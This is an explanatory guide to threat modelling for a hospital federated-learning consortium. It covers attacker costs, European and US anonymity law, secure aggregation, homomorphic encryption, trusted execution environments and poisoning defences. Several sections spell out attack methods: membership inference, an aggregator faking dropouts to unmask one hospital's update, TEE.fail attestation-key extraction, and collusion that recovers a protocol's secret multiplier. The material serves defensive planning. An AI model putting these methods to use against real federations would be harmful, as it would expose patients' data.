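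Secure aggregation did not stop the attack, because the sum of the clients' updates still revealed enough about their data. In the main medical test, adding light noise to the updates cut the score for normal answers from 7.69 to 3.69 even without a backdoor. The advertisement still appeared every time.

The experiments covered only text, so they don't show how well the method would work on an X-ray classifier. But the final step would have the same weakness. None of the six hospitals can check alone that the released model is the true average, because it doesn't have the others' updates. Zhu and colleagues point to ELSA, a protocol that checks whether the server combined the updates correctly, but say that such protocols still require a lot of resources for models with billions of weights. An ordinary X-ray classifier is far smaller, so the check may be practical for the hospitals.

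## Pricing an attack: the attacker's outlay and the victims' loss

"Cost" has two meanings in a threat model. The attacker's outlay helps the hospitals judge how likely an attack is, while the victims' loss shows how much harm it would do. The two can differ greatly. MedLeak needs only a gaming graphics card and a few seconds of computing, but the hospital whose scans it recovers might have to notify hundreds of patients. In Europe, the outlay also helps determine whether an update or a model legally counts as personal data.

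### The attacker's outlay

The table itemises the outlay for three adversaries from earlier sections. Most entries are judgements.

| Item | Aggregator employee who wants scans | Hospital looking for former patients in an HIV study | Intruder who alters the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Comes with the job | Comes with membership | A stolen login or an unpatched flaw |
| Auxiliary data | Public X-rays | Its own patients' records | Public X-rays |
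| Computing | One graphics card | One graphics card for about a day | One graphics card |
| Skill | Machine learning | Machine learning | Machine learning and breaking into servers |
| Working time | Days to weeks | A couple of weeks | Weeks |
| Risk of being caught | Low, since reading leaves little trace | Low | Higher, since altered models leave evidence at the hospitals |

Two Swedish healthcare providers estimated the work at a "couple of weeks" in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), a report by the Swedish privacy authority, IMY, on a federated pilot.

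Labour usually costs far more than computing. Suppose the hospital rents a graphics processor for 26 hours at €1 to €3 an hour and pays a specialist €50 to €150 an hour for 80 hours. The computing costs €26 to €78 and the labour €4,000 to €12,000. Cheaper computing would barely change the total, but ready-made attack code could cut it sharply. The attacker can also spread the total over many targets. If the attack correctly flags 30 patients, as in an earlier example, it costs roughly €130 to €400 per patient.

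An attacker who lacks the skill can buy it. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a July 2026 draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, gives the example of a company's business partner that cannot re-identify the data itself but could easily hire someone who can. The guidelines still count that method of re-identification. The threat model should therefore give a price for skill instead of treating an adversary who lacks it as incapable.

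An attacker who cares only about gain goes ahead if

$$pV > C + qL$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ the value of the data to the attacker, $C$ the outlay, $q$ the chance of being caught and $L$ the loss if caught. Suppose the data is worth €20,000 and the attack works 30% of the time, so the expected gain is €6,000. Paying a specialist €8,000 makes no sense. An aggregator employee who already has the skill and the access might spend only €500. If being caught would cost that employee €50,000 in lost salary, the attack stops paying once the chance of being caught exceeds 11%. Regular log reviews by someone outside the aggregator's team could make that difference.

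The EDPB also weighs the data's value to the attacker, which need not be financial, against the effort and risk of an attack. But it cautions against relying on a lack of motive. Motives are hard to demonstrate and can change, and people also identify patients by accident or because someone forces them to. A poor return therefore makes an attack less likely but does not rule it out.

### The cheapest other way to the same data

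A criminal who wants to sell patient records has little reason to attack a model. A stolen login to a hospital's records system can expose names, addresses and diagnoses, whereas a reconstructed X-ray usually has no name attached. The hundreds of large US breaches mentioned earlier suggest that more direct attacks often work.

Other adversaries face different costs. The aggregator's employee has no login at any of the hospitals, so the updates may be the cheapest way to obtain their patients' data. Someone who wants to corrupt diagnoses at six hospitals might be able to do it by poisoning one hospital's updates instead of breaking into all six. The threat model should compare the costs of each adversary's available routes to the same goal.

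A poorly protected records system can also make the updates easier to attack. In another EDPB example, a media company wants to share data that can be re-identified only with information on the company's own servers. The servers' security is out of date, so hackers could steal that information and intercept the shared data, which means the data is not anonymous to them. In a federation, a thief who copied part of a hospital's archive would gain better auxiliary data for attacking the rest.

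### The victims' loss

| Loss | Who bears it | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of private facts | Patients | People exposed, how easily others could recognise them, and what the facts could do to them |
| Misdiagnosis | Patients | Extra errors per scan, times the scans read before anyone notices |
| Retraining | The consortium | Staff, computing and repeated clinical validation |
| Notification | The hospitals | People to contact, legal advice and a helpline |
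| Penalties and claims | Hospitals, and perhaps the aggregator | Legal maximums and past decisions in similar cases |
| A site leaving | The remaining sites | Lost data and accuracy, and the time needed to replace it |

The harm from misdiagnosis is easier to measure in patients than in euros. Suppose the six hospitals read 50,000 chest X-rays a year and 5% show pneumonia. If poisoning lowers the share of pneumonia cases that the model detects from 90% to 85%, it misses another 125 patients a year. Radiologists may catch some of these cases, so the estimate should also include how much radiologists rely on the model.

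Replacing a hospital in the federation can take longer than retraining the model. Fröhlich (2025) writes in *Reality Check* that meeting all the legal and ethical requirements for a European health-data project can easily take one to two years. Partners often then have to agree on costs, intellectual property and liability. Models in routine care must also meet the EU's medical device rules, which require rigorous validation and monitoring.

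IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* puts the average cost of a healthcare breach at $7.42 million, which covers detection, notification, the later response and lost business. The figure is for ordinary data breaches, such as stolen records, so it may help a consortium estimate the cost of notifying patients and responding to a leak. It does not measure what an attack on a federated model would cost, and it leaves out the harm of a wrong diagnosis.

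The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For security failures, the limits are €10 million or 2%. Countries can set their own rules for fining public bodies, and Sweden caps those fines at 10 million kronor. In the United States, the 2024 inflation adjustment capped civil penalties under the health privacy law, HIPAA, at about $2.13 million a year for repeated violations of the same provision. These figures are maximums, so they can't be used to estimate what a regulator would charge for a leak through model updates.

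The attack studies in the earlier sections used simulations, so they don't count attacks on working hospital federations either. Fröhlich describes federated learning in healthcare as early and exploratory. A search of the EU's research project database in January 2025 found only eight health projects whose objectives mentioned it, and two had recently finished. With so few targets, an absence of reported attacks would be weak evidence of safety. An aggregator that secretly reads updates might also leave no evidence of an attack.

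### Ranking threats with ranges

Without incident counts, a single figure such as "3.7% a year" would claim knowledge that nobody has. A range shows how uncertain the estimate is, and can still be enough to rank some threats:

1. For each threat, write down the lowest and highest plausible chance over the project's life, with the reasons for both.
2. Do the same for the number of patients affected, and keep financial losses in a separate column.
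3. Multiply the two low figures together, then the two high ones.
4. Rank one threat above another if its whole range is higher. If the ranges overlap, compare the kind of harm, or look for a fact that would narrow them.

The figures below are invented to show the method.

| Threat over five years | Chance | Patients affected | Chance × patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregator employee reconstructs scans from large-batch updates | 5–30% | 0–5 exposed | 0–1.5 |
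| Intruder alters the model to recover scans | 1–5% | 200–2,000 exposed | 2–100 |
| Export error swaps labels at one hospital | 10–40% | 50–500 misdiagnosed | 5–200 |

The employee ranks last for any values within these ranges. The ranges for the export error and the intruder overlap, and their counts measure different harms. A missed pneumonia can kill, so the consortium might reasonably deal with the export error first. It could also find out how quickly each hospital installs security fixes, which would narrow the range for the intruder.

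Managers often ask for an expected loss in money, which is the sum of each threat's probability $p_i$ times its loss $L_i$:

$$E = \sum_i p_i L_i$$

If the intruder's attack has a 1% to 5% chance of causing a loss between €500,000 and €8 million, the expected loss is between €5,000 and €400,000. Reporting only the midpoint would hide this eightyfold range. The expected loss is also the same for a 1% chance of losing €10 million as for a certain loss of €100,000, although a small hospital might survive only the second. And it adds the hospital's legal bill to a patient's lost health as if the same person bore both.

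Shared causes also make the probability of an attack hard to estimate. If each of six hospitals independently had a 2% chance of a compromised training computer, the chance of all six being compromised would be about one in 16 billion. A single flaw in software they all run could raise that chance to 1%. Attackers will also change targets when the hospitals improve one defence, so earlier estimates may no longer apply.

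The calculation is more useful in reverse, to find how much a control must lower the chance of an attack to pay for itself. Suppose a control costs €30,000 over the project's life. If an attack would cost the hospitals €8 million, the control must lower the chance by about 0.4 percentage points. If an attack would cost them €500,000, it must lower the chance by six points, which is impossible when the chance is at most 5%. The decision therefore depends mainly on the size of the loss, though the hospitals may still buy the control to protect patients even if it saves no money.

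### Why the outlay matters in European law

The GDPR applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. Under recital 26, an explanatory passage in the regulation, anyone deciding whether a person is identifiable must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology. The EU's Court of Justice accepts that a method is not reasonably likely to be used if it is practically impossible, if the law prohibits it, or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, so that the risk of identification is in reality insignificant. The cost of an attack can therefore affect whether a hospital needs a legal basis for sending an update.

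The EDPB (2024) applied this test to trained AI models in Opinion 28/2024. It concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and asked regulators to judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract their data from the model or obtain it through queries is insignificant. An average attack score near chance is therefore not enough to show that a model is anonymous.

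The required testing also depends on who has access to the model. The EDPB distinguishes a public model, which unknown people can attack in unknown ways, from one that only employees can use. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the test covered. Regulators should ideally look for the threat model among the organisation's documents. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the protection works, it can find that the organisation has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

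A court ruling in September 2025 made the identity of the recipient more important. Under it, the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*). In that case, the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks, had sent the consultancy Deloitte pseudonymised comments from Banco Popular's shareholders (PPC Land, *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data*). The board still had to tell the shareholders who would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data for the board when it collected them.

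An update might likewise be personal data for the hospital that computed it but anonymous for an aggregator with no realistic way to invert it. The EDPB's draft guidelines limit this argument. Under them, an organisation that processes data on someone else's behalf has to judge whether the data is personal from that party's perspective. An update that is personal data for the hospitals is therefore also personal data for a company that aggregates it on their instructions. A research institute that sets its own purposes would be judged by its own means of inverting the update.

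Under the draft, a hospital also cannot treat a ban in a contract as equivalent to a ban in law, although a contractual ban can support technical measures. The hospital can generally assume that people will obey the law, but evidence of weak enforcement or earlier violations can overturn that assumption. The draft lists rogue employees, unethical companies and cybercriminals among the possible adversaries. The EDPB recommends reassessing anonymity periodically, because attacks improve and more auxiliary data becomes available.

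In one of its tests, which resembles an experiment from the section on published models, an analyst draws a conclusion about a person from the data, then repeats the process with that person's records removed. If the conclusion stays the same, it comes from the wider population and does not by itself make the data personal. This would apply to an insurer's guess that a customer has HIV if a model trained without that customer gave the same answer. The conclusion of a successful membership inference would probably change, because the attack depends on the difference the customer's record makes.

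These guidelines are still a draft, and the consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The law may change too. The European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data in November 2025. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies urged to reject commission’s GDPR change* (2026) reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed it in February, arguing that it went "far beyond" a technical amendment. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position keeps the current definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so hospitals should apply the existing test for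 now.

HIPAA gives American hospitals two ways to treat health data as de-identified. They can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, provided they don't know that the remaining information could identify someone. Or an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, given the information the expected recipient could reasonably obtain. The attacker's outlay matters mainly to the expert's assessment. A hospital that only checked a model update against the list could overlook gradient inversion, because a file of weights contains no readable names or dates.

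### The Swedish pilot

IMY applied the European test to a federation in 2022. Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported them. The providers set up a trial of the system without real patient data.

Each provider would train on details such as sex, age and length of stay, and the shared model would give each patient a readmission score between 0 and 1. IMY asked whether combining the providers' weights would disclose one provider's patient data to the other.

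The providers identified two attacks, and IMY describes how each would work. In the membership inference attack, one provider:

1. feeds the shared model its own patients' records and some invented ones, and notes the scores;
2. trains a second model to use those scores to recognise records that were in the training data;
3. applies this second model to similar records from outside its own data;
4. removes its own patients, so that any remaining matches probably belong to the other provider.

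This requires the two groups of patients to be fairly similar. If the attacker could link the record to a person, a correct match would reveal that the person had heart failure.

The other attack was model inversion. The attacker starts with a random record, changes its values until the readmission score approaches 1, and treats the result as a probable training record. As described, this is weak evidence that the record was in the training data. A score near 1 means that the model predicts a readmission, and an invented patient with severe heart failure could get the same score.

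The providers thought an attacker would need the shared model, its own training data, specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks, and might still fail. They may have overestimated the difficulty, because plain averaging between only two sites would also have let each site recover the other's exact update.

IMY's *English Summary* calls extraction "possible, albeit cumbersome" and concludes that the providers would be disclosing personal data to each other. The full Swedish report says more cautiously that such disclosure "cannot be ruled out". Both versions limit the conclusion to this project. Neither reports that anyone carried out an attack, so the pilot does not demonstrate a leak of patient data.

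IMY thought the providers appeared to have a legal basis for training on their own patients' data, as part of improving care. But the finding meant that they needed a separate basis for disclosure to each other, and Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret. IMY did not assess whether an exception to that secrecy applied. It suggested looking into simpler models, less overtraining and differential privacy, but the pilot did not test them.

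The providers might have a better argument today because both are public authorities. The EDPB's media-company example treats a public authority as properly bound by the law, so an illegal method of identification need not count against it. A Swedish provider could argue that secrecy law makes an attack on its partner's patients unlikely enough to ignore. That argument would not cover an employee acting alone, and a couple of weeks is not much time for someone trying to find one particular patient.

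## Matching system designs to the adversaries they stop

Encrypting the updates could have protected the two Swedish healthcare providers from an outside aggregator, but not from each other, because each would still have received the average and could have subtracted its own contribution. A consortium therefore has to choose a design for each adversary in its threat model.

The table compares the main designs. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In serverless training, hospitals exchange updates directly, without an aggregator.

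| Design | Adversary it answers | What it hides or limits | Assumption it rests on | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federation | A thief who breaks into a central store of records | Patient records, which stay at each hospital | Nobody analyses the updates they receive | Every update, the shared models and the published model |
| Encrypted channels | A network eavesdropper | The contents of messages in transit | Both ends check identities and guard their keys | Message size and timing, and everything the aggregator receives |
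| Secure aggregation | A curious aggregator | Which site sent what | Enough sites take part and few enough collude | The sum and the published model; poisoned updates go unseen |
| Homomorphic encryption | A curious aggregator or its cloud host | The updates, from anyone without the key | No key holder helps the aggregator | Whatever the key holders decrypt; poisoned updates go unseen |
| Trusted execution environment | The host's remote administrators, or an intruder in its operating system | The updates while the aggregator combines them | The chip and program are sound, and no attacker can touch the machine | The average that every site receives, and any bug in the program |
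| Robust aggregation | A site that sends extreme updates | The influence of outliers | Most sites are honest and send similar updates | Every privacy threat, and poisoned updates that look normal |
| Serverless training | A central aggregator | Each update, from everyone except chosen neighbours | The neighbours are trustworthy, or a further protocol hides updates from them | Updates to neighbours, and the model to poisoning |
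| Restricted release | Outsiders who would download the model | The weights, and sometimes the scores | No member or host leaks a copy | Whatever the service's answers reveal |

Encrypted channels don't hide updates from the server that receives them, though suppliers sometimes describe these channels as if they protected updates from everyone. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* explains that certificates secured the connections in an earlier product, but the server could still see the raw updates.

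### Secure aggregation with masks that cancel

*Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard protocol, SecAgg. Each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One site adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so it cancels out when the aggregator sums the updates.

In an earlier example, hospitals A, B and C contributed 0.40, 0.10 and −0.05 to the average. The software converts these to whole numbers of hundredths and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 100, as a clock does with 12. Suppose A and B agree on the number 61, A and C on 27, and B and C on 90.

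| Hospital | Contribution | Masks | Total | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +61 + 27 | 128 | 28 |
| B | 10 | −61 + 90 | 39 | 39 |
| C | −5 | −27 − 90 | −122 | 78 |

The aggregator adds 28, 39 and 78, gets 145 and keeps 45, which stands for the correct average change of 0.45. A's 28 alone reveals nothing, because any contribution could have produced it with some choice of masks. In general, site $i$ sends

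$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} p_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} p_{ij} \pmod{M}$$

where $x_i$ is its contribution, $p_{ij}$ is the mask it shares with site $j$, and $M$ is the number at which the arithmetic wraps round. A real update needs a mask for every weight. Each pair of hospitals therefore agrees on one short key, and both use the same random number generator to expand it into millions of masks.

If C's connection fails before it sends its number, the aggregator gets 28 + 39 = 67 instead of 50, because nothing cancels the masks that A and B share with C. To prepare for this, every hospital splits its key into shares and gives them to the others. If enough hospitals hand over their shares of C's key, the aggregator can rebuild C's masks and remove them.

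A dishonest aggregator could exploit this by keeping C's 78 and claiming that C dropped out. It would learn the masks 27 and 90 and add them back to get 195. The remainder of 95 stands for C's contribution, −5. SecAgg prevents this by making each hospital add a second, private mask. The other hospitals also hold shares of that mask, and for each hospital they release either the key or the private mask, never both.

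The aggregator can still try to get both by telling some hospitals that C dropped out and others that it didn't. Jiang and colleagues give the number of accomplices $x$ that this takes when $s$ sites take part and rebuilding a secret requires $t$ shares:

$$x \ge 2t - s$$

With six hospitals, the aggregator needs two accomplices if four shares are required and none if only three are required. The higher limit given in an earlier section, where a protocol that requires four responses withstands three colluding hospitals, applies only if the aggregator reports dropouts truthfully. The six hospitals should therefore check whether a supplier's collusion figure is for an aggregator that reports dropouts truthfully or for one that may lie about them.

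The masks also have to change every round. If A used the same total mask of 88 twice and sent 28 and then 26, anyone who saw both numbers would know that its contribution had fallen by 2. *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* (Zhang, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) reports this flaw in MicroSecAgg, a protocol that reused masks to reduce communication. The paper recommends combining the fixed key with something that changes, such as the round number.

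Even when secure aggregation works perfectly, it hides only who sent what. It leaves the sum and the published model unprotected, and MedLeak recovered near-perfect scans from such a sum. Limiting what the sum reveals requires another tool, such as differential privacy.

### Who holds the key in homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the aggregator in the example would add encrypted versions of 40, 10 and −5 to get an encrypted 45, without being able to read any of these numbers. Anyone with the secret key could decrypt all four.

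Two systems that both use homomorphic encryption can protect against different adversaries. In NVIDIA's design, the hospitals hold the decryption key and the server doesn't. In mohammad's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption and Flower*, a community example for the Flower framework, the server decrypts the total. That server could also decrypt each hospital's update, so the hospitals would have to trust it not to.

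If all hospitals share the same key and one of them passes it to the aggregator, the aggregator can read every hospital's updates, including any encrypted ones it has stored since the first round. Malware that steals the key from one hospital would have the same effect. With secure aggregation and a suitable threshold, an aggregator colluding with one of six hospitals would learn only the sum of the other five hospitals' updates. Homomorphic encryption with a shared key is therefore a poor choice if the threat model includes even one colluding hospital.

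*Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (Costa, Correia and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in systems where each site encrypts its update with a fast ordinary cipher and uses homomorphic encryption only for the cipher's key. A site that intercepts another's messages can decrypt that key with the shared homomorphic key and then read the update.

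The paper tests two remedies with 12 clients and images of digits. One hides the cipher key behind a mask that the server removes, and the other adds a layer of encryption that only the server can undo. Both kept the model's accuracy and added little overhead. Ordinary encrypted channels should also stop this kind of interception. But the paper assumes no site colludes with the server, so its remedies don't help against a hospital that gives its key away.

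Spreading the power to decrypt across several parties helps. *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025) describes threshold encryption, in which several parties must cooperate to decrypt, and multi-key encryption, in which each party encrypts with its own key. If decryption requires four of the six hospitals, a single corrupt member can't decrypt anything alone. *Skefl* (2022) describes multi-key schemes as too slow for production, but a newer design described below uses one with much better results.

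The extra data and training time from encrypting with a shared key look manageable for hospitals. NVIDIA tested this encryption in an older product, Clara Train 4.0, on a model that outlines the spleen in CT scans. Encrypting the whole model increased each message from 19 to 283 megabytes and lengthened training by 16% to 20%. Over 200 rounds, a hospital would upload about 57 gigabytes. The server and clients shared one machine in this test, so a slow connection would add more time.

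Encrypting only three important layers cut the message to 43 megabytes and the extra time to 5% or less, but it left the other layers readable, and the test didn't measure what an attacker could recover from them. *MedHE* puts the usual increase in traffic at five to ten times, compared with fifteen times in NVIDIA's test, so a consortium should measure the increase on its own model.

### Attestation and TEE.fail

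A trusted execution environment lets the aggregator work on readable updates inside a protected part of the processor. The hospitals can't see inside the rented server, so they need evidence that the protection is on and that the right program is running. Attestation provides it, roughly as follows:

1. The processor loads the aggregation program into protected memory and computes a cryptographic hash of it.
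2. It signs a report containing the hash and its own security settings, using a key that depends on a secret inside the chip.
3. Each hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, then compares the hash with that of the program it reviewed.
4. If everything matches, the hospital sends its update through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory.

The signature is trustworthy only while the signing key stays secret. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with physical access to the machine can extract the key. The attack uses a device placed between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. Server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory location in the same way each time, and those repetitions revealed enough to work out the key. The attack succeeded on fully updated Intel machines and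 broke protections on AMD's newest server chips.

The second-hand equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. A consortium might reasonably have ignored the attack at the older price, but the equipment now costs less than a few days of a specialist's time.

This matters for an adversary who has physical access to the server and can also meet the requirement of controlling its operating system. That could be a technician at the cloud company, or staff at a hospital that keeps the aggregator in its own server room. An intruder who works only over the network can't attach the device. But someone who has extracted a key from their own machine can use it to sign false attestation reports for an unprotected computer. A hospital might then check the attestation, find nothing wrong and send its updates to that computer.

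The manufacturers don't regard this as a flaw they have to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no planned mitigation, because the product doesn't promise to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what this technology should protect against.

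The protection still works against host administrators with only remote access, who probably outnumber the people who can open the machine. But a consortium that pays for it because it distrusts the host entirely isn't getting the protection it wants. The threat model should therefore list the host's remote administrators and its data-centre staff separately.

Sakurai (2026) says no hardware fix is close and proposes a stopgap in *TEE Anchor*. Ordinary attestation doesn't reveal who manages a machine, so an organisation with well-guarded premises would sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors, and hospitals would accept only certified processors. The check took about five milliseconds in tests on two kinds of Intel protection.

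This would stop an attacker from passing off a machine at home as one in a guarded data centre, but it would not stop an attack by a technician inside the data centre, whom Sakurai excludes from the threat model. Combining processors from several manufacturers, an idea mentioned in an earlier section, helps less than it once seemed to, because a person who can open all the machines may be able to attack each of them. Different organisations would need to hold the processors.

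Physical access isn't always necessary either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret for attestation from an older generation of AMD server processors.

The program running inside the protected environment can also undo the protection. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* warns that attestation won't detect code altered before launch unless the design extends the check from the hardware to the application. A bug in the application can leak data, and checkpoints saved to disk may be readable on the host. NVIDIA still labels this feature a technical preview.

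### Removing the central server

Six hospitals could avoid having to choose an aggregator to trust by exchanging updates among themselves. In the simplest version, each hospital sends its update to one or more neighbours, which average what they receive. This removes the single machine where an intruder could collect every hospital's updates, but the neighbours see individual updates, as an aggregator would. Hospitals that compete for patients may therefore prefer an outside aggregator.

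Cryptography can hide the updates from the neighbours. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing serverless framework of this kind as flexible and theoretically sound but of limited practical use for large-scale training. That limitation may not apply to a federation as small as six hospitals.

*FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025) keeps the servers but splits the training between pairs of sites. Each site splits its data into random-looking pieces and shares them with its partner. The servers send out the model split in the same way, so neither partner alone can read the model or the other's data. This protects the model from the hospitals, which none of the designs in the table does. However, the consortium's lawyers would need to know that pieces of patient data leave the hospital, even if each piece is meaningless alone.

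FuSeFL requires a trusted server to keep partners anonymous so that they can't collude, but this is a weak safeguard in a small federation. In a federation of six hospitals, each has only five possible partners, so if the pairs rotate evenly, two colluding hospitals train together every fifth round and can combine their pieces to read the model. FuSeFL also has no defence against poisoning.

### Hidden updates can be poisoned updates

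The masks that protect C's patients would also protect an attacker at C. If C sent a poisoned contribution of −40 instead of −5, the aggregator would receive 43 instead of 78, and neither number would look suspicious. An aggregator that sees only the sum can't use the median, the trimmed mean or Krum.

One compromise is to keep the updates hidden but make each site prove that its update is within a size limit. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything else about the update. In the earlier example of model replacement, an attacker in a group of six needed a change of 2.40 to move the shared weight from 0.50 to 0.90 in one round. A limit of 0.50 for each weight would reduce that movement from 0.40 to 0.083 per round.

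But a hospital takes part in every round, and could cover the distance in five rounds if the others' training didn't pull the weight back. A size limit slows an attacker down but doesn't identify one. It has an advantage over the median, because the children's hospital in the earlier example, whose honest change was 0.50, would keep its full influence.

These proofs used to add a lot of overhead. In *RoFL* (2021), they multiplied each client's traffic by 48 to 72, depending on how the protocol measured size. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) needs only three exchanges of messages per sum, whereas the closest earlier protocol needs more as clients join. Each client does about 1.6 times as much computation as in that earlier protocol. However, *Armadillo*'s test settings allow for at most 5% dishonest clients, and one dishonest hospital in a group of six (17%) would exceed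 that limit.

Several servers can jointly run a stronger check. In PRoVeFL, each site encrypts its update, splits it among two or more servers and multiplies it by a random number $r$ that nobody knows. The servers decrypt only comparisons between the multiplied updates. Multiplying every update by the same number doesn't change which updates are close together, so the servers can still run Krum or the trimmed mean. In the earlier Krum example, hospital 3 had the lowest total distance, 0.0022. With $r = 7$, every squared distance is multiplied by 49, so hospital 3's total rises to 0.1078 and is still the lowest.

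Kasyap and colleagues promise that updates stay private from the servers unless all the servers collude, but the arithmetic suggests that two hospitals colluding with a single server could also expose them. For the trimmed mean, the servers decrypt $r(u_i - u_j)$ for every pair of hospitals and every weight. Suppose hospitals 1 and 4 tell one server that they sent 0.10 and 0.16. That server sees −0.42 for the pair, divides by the true difference of −0.06 and gets $r = 7$. It can then work out every other hospital's update, because it knows how much each differs from hospital 1's. A consortium worried about two hospitals colluding with a server should ask how an implementation prevents this.

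The table brings together the overheads. The ELSA figures come from Kasyap and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own system.

| Design | Check on hidden updates | Reported overhead | Whom the sites must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Size | 51 to 75 MB per client for 262,000 weights | The server, to follow the protocol |
| Armadillo | Size | About 1.6 times the client computation of the closest earlier protocol | The server, to follow the protocol |
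| ELSA | Size | 7.3 seconds and 7.3 GB for 273,000 weights | At least one of two servers |
| PRoVeFL | Size | 0.85 seconds and 0.006 GB for 273,000 weights | At least one server |
| PRoVeFL | Trimmed mean or Krum | 0.061 or 0.110 GB for ten sites and 100,000 weights | At least one server |

Krum and the trimmed mean compare every pair of sites, so they need less traffic in small federations. With 200 sites, the traffic for Krum rose from 0.110 to 26 gigabytes. The models in these tests were small, though, whereas a standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. If traffic grows in proportion to model size, ten hospitals training a ResNet-18 would exchange about 7 gigabytes per round with the trimmed mean and 12 with Krum. A consortium could probably manage that to train a model once, but not to retrain it every night.

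PRoVeFL's accuracy on everyday pictures fell little even when 40% of the clients were malicious, but accuracy on normal inputs is a poor test for backdoors. The defense rules also still have their usual weakness after encryption. According to *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), each family of rules relies on a different sign of an attack, such as abnormal values or distance from a cluster of honest updates, and modern attackers craft updates without those signs.

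A trusted execution environment can also provide both privacy and a poisoning defence, since the program inside can read individual updates and take their median without revealing either to the operator. This avoids most of the cryptographic overhead. However, both protections then depend on the same chip, so an attacker who extracts its keys could defeat both.

Checking whether the aggregator is honest is a separate problem. The researchers who built the aggregator described in an earlier section, which added a backdoor after the last round, suggested ELSA as a possible remedy. Kasyap and colleagues, however, list ELSA as unable to verify the aggregation, and say that PRoVeFL can, provided one server is honest. The two papers may disagree because they define verification differently. A consortium that includes a dishonest aggregator in its threat model should check exactly which steps a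 protocol proves were done correctly, and to which parties.

### What the platforms offer

Few of these combinations are available in ordinary software. The survey by Chen and colleagues found no poisoning defence in 11 of 14 platforms. Seven of the 14 list secure aggregation, six list homomorphic encryption and only one lists trusted execution environments. Only IBM's platform and Flower list both secure aggregation and a robust rule, and the two may not work together.

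Checking three platforms against other sources shows that the survey is a starting point and not a buying guide.

| Platform | Entry in the survey | What other sources add |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | A simulator, with differential privacy, secure aggregation, Krum and Bulyan, a related rule | Built-in secure aggregation, and code that also runs outside a simulation |
| IBM | Homomorphic encryption, secure aggregation, Krum and others | Documentation from June 2024 confirms the homomorphic encryption |
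| NVIDIA FLARE | Not listed | Encrypted channels, differential privacy, homomorphic encryption, and trusted execution environments in preview |

The label "simulator" is too narrow for Flower. Malpetti and colleagues used its built-in SecAgg+ protocol, a faster version of SecAgg, for their gene-activity model. They ran it in simulation but say that a real consortium would only have to configure the network and infrastructure, without changing their Python code. The FLA³ platform described earlier, which five institutions installed, is also built on Flower. IBM's page, *Applying homomorphic encryption for security and privacy* (2024), supports only part of the survey's entry and does not cover whether Krum works on encrypted updates.

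The survey's omission of FLARE matters more for hospitals because NVIDIA designed it for organisations that keep control of their own security. According to NVIDIA's current security overview, each hospital sets its own rules for which jobs may run and which privacy filters apply to outgoing updates, and the central server can't override them. A hospital could therefore require noise on every update even if the coordinator's settings omit it.

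The overview also names poisoning as a concern, but none of the six groups of protections it lists is a rule for screening harmful updates. A consortium could add such a rule itself, but could not combine it with FLARE's homomorphic encryption without solving the conflict between hiding updates and inspecting them. Before choosing a platform, the six hospitals should ask the supplier to run the exact combination of protections they need, on a model of the right size, with one hospital offline and another sending poisoned updates.

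## Setting a differential privacy budget for a stated adversary

Differential privacy adds random noise to training, which limits what the sum of the updates or the published model can reveal about any one patient.

*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) explains the idea with a survey method from 1965. A person asked whether they use illegal drugs flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads or no for tails. Drug users then say yes 75% of the time and everyone else 25%. A yes is three times as likely from a user as from a non-user, so it is some evidence of drug use but not proof, whatever else the listener knows.

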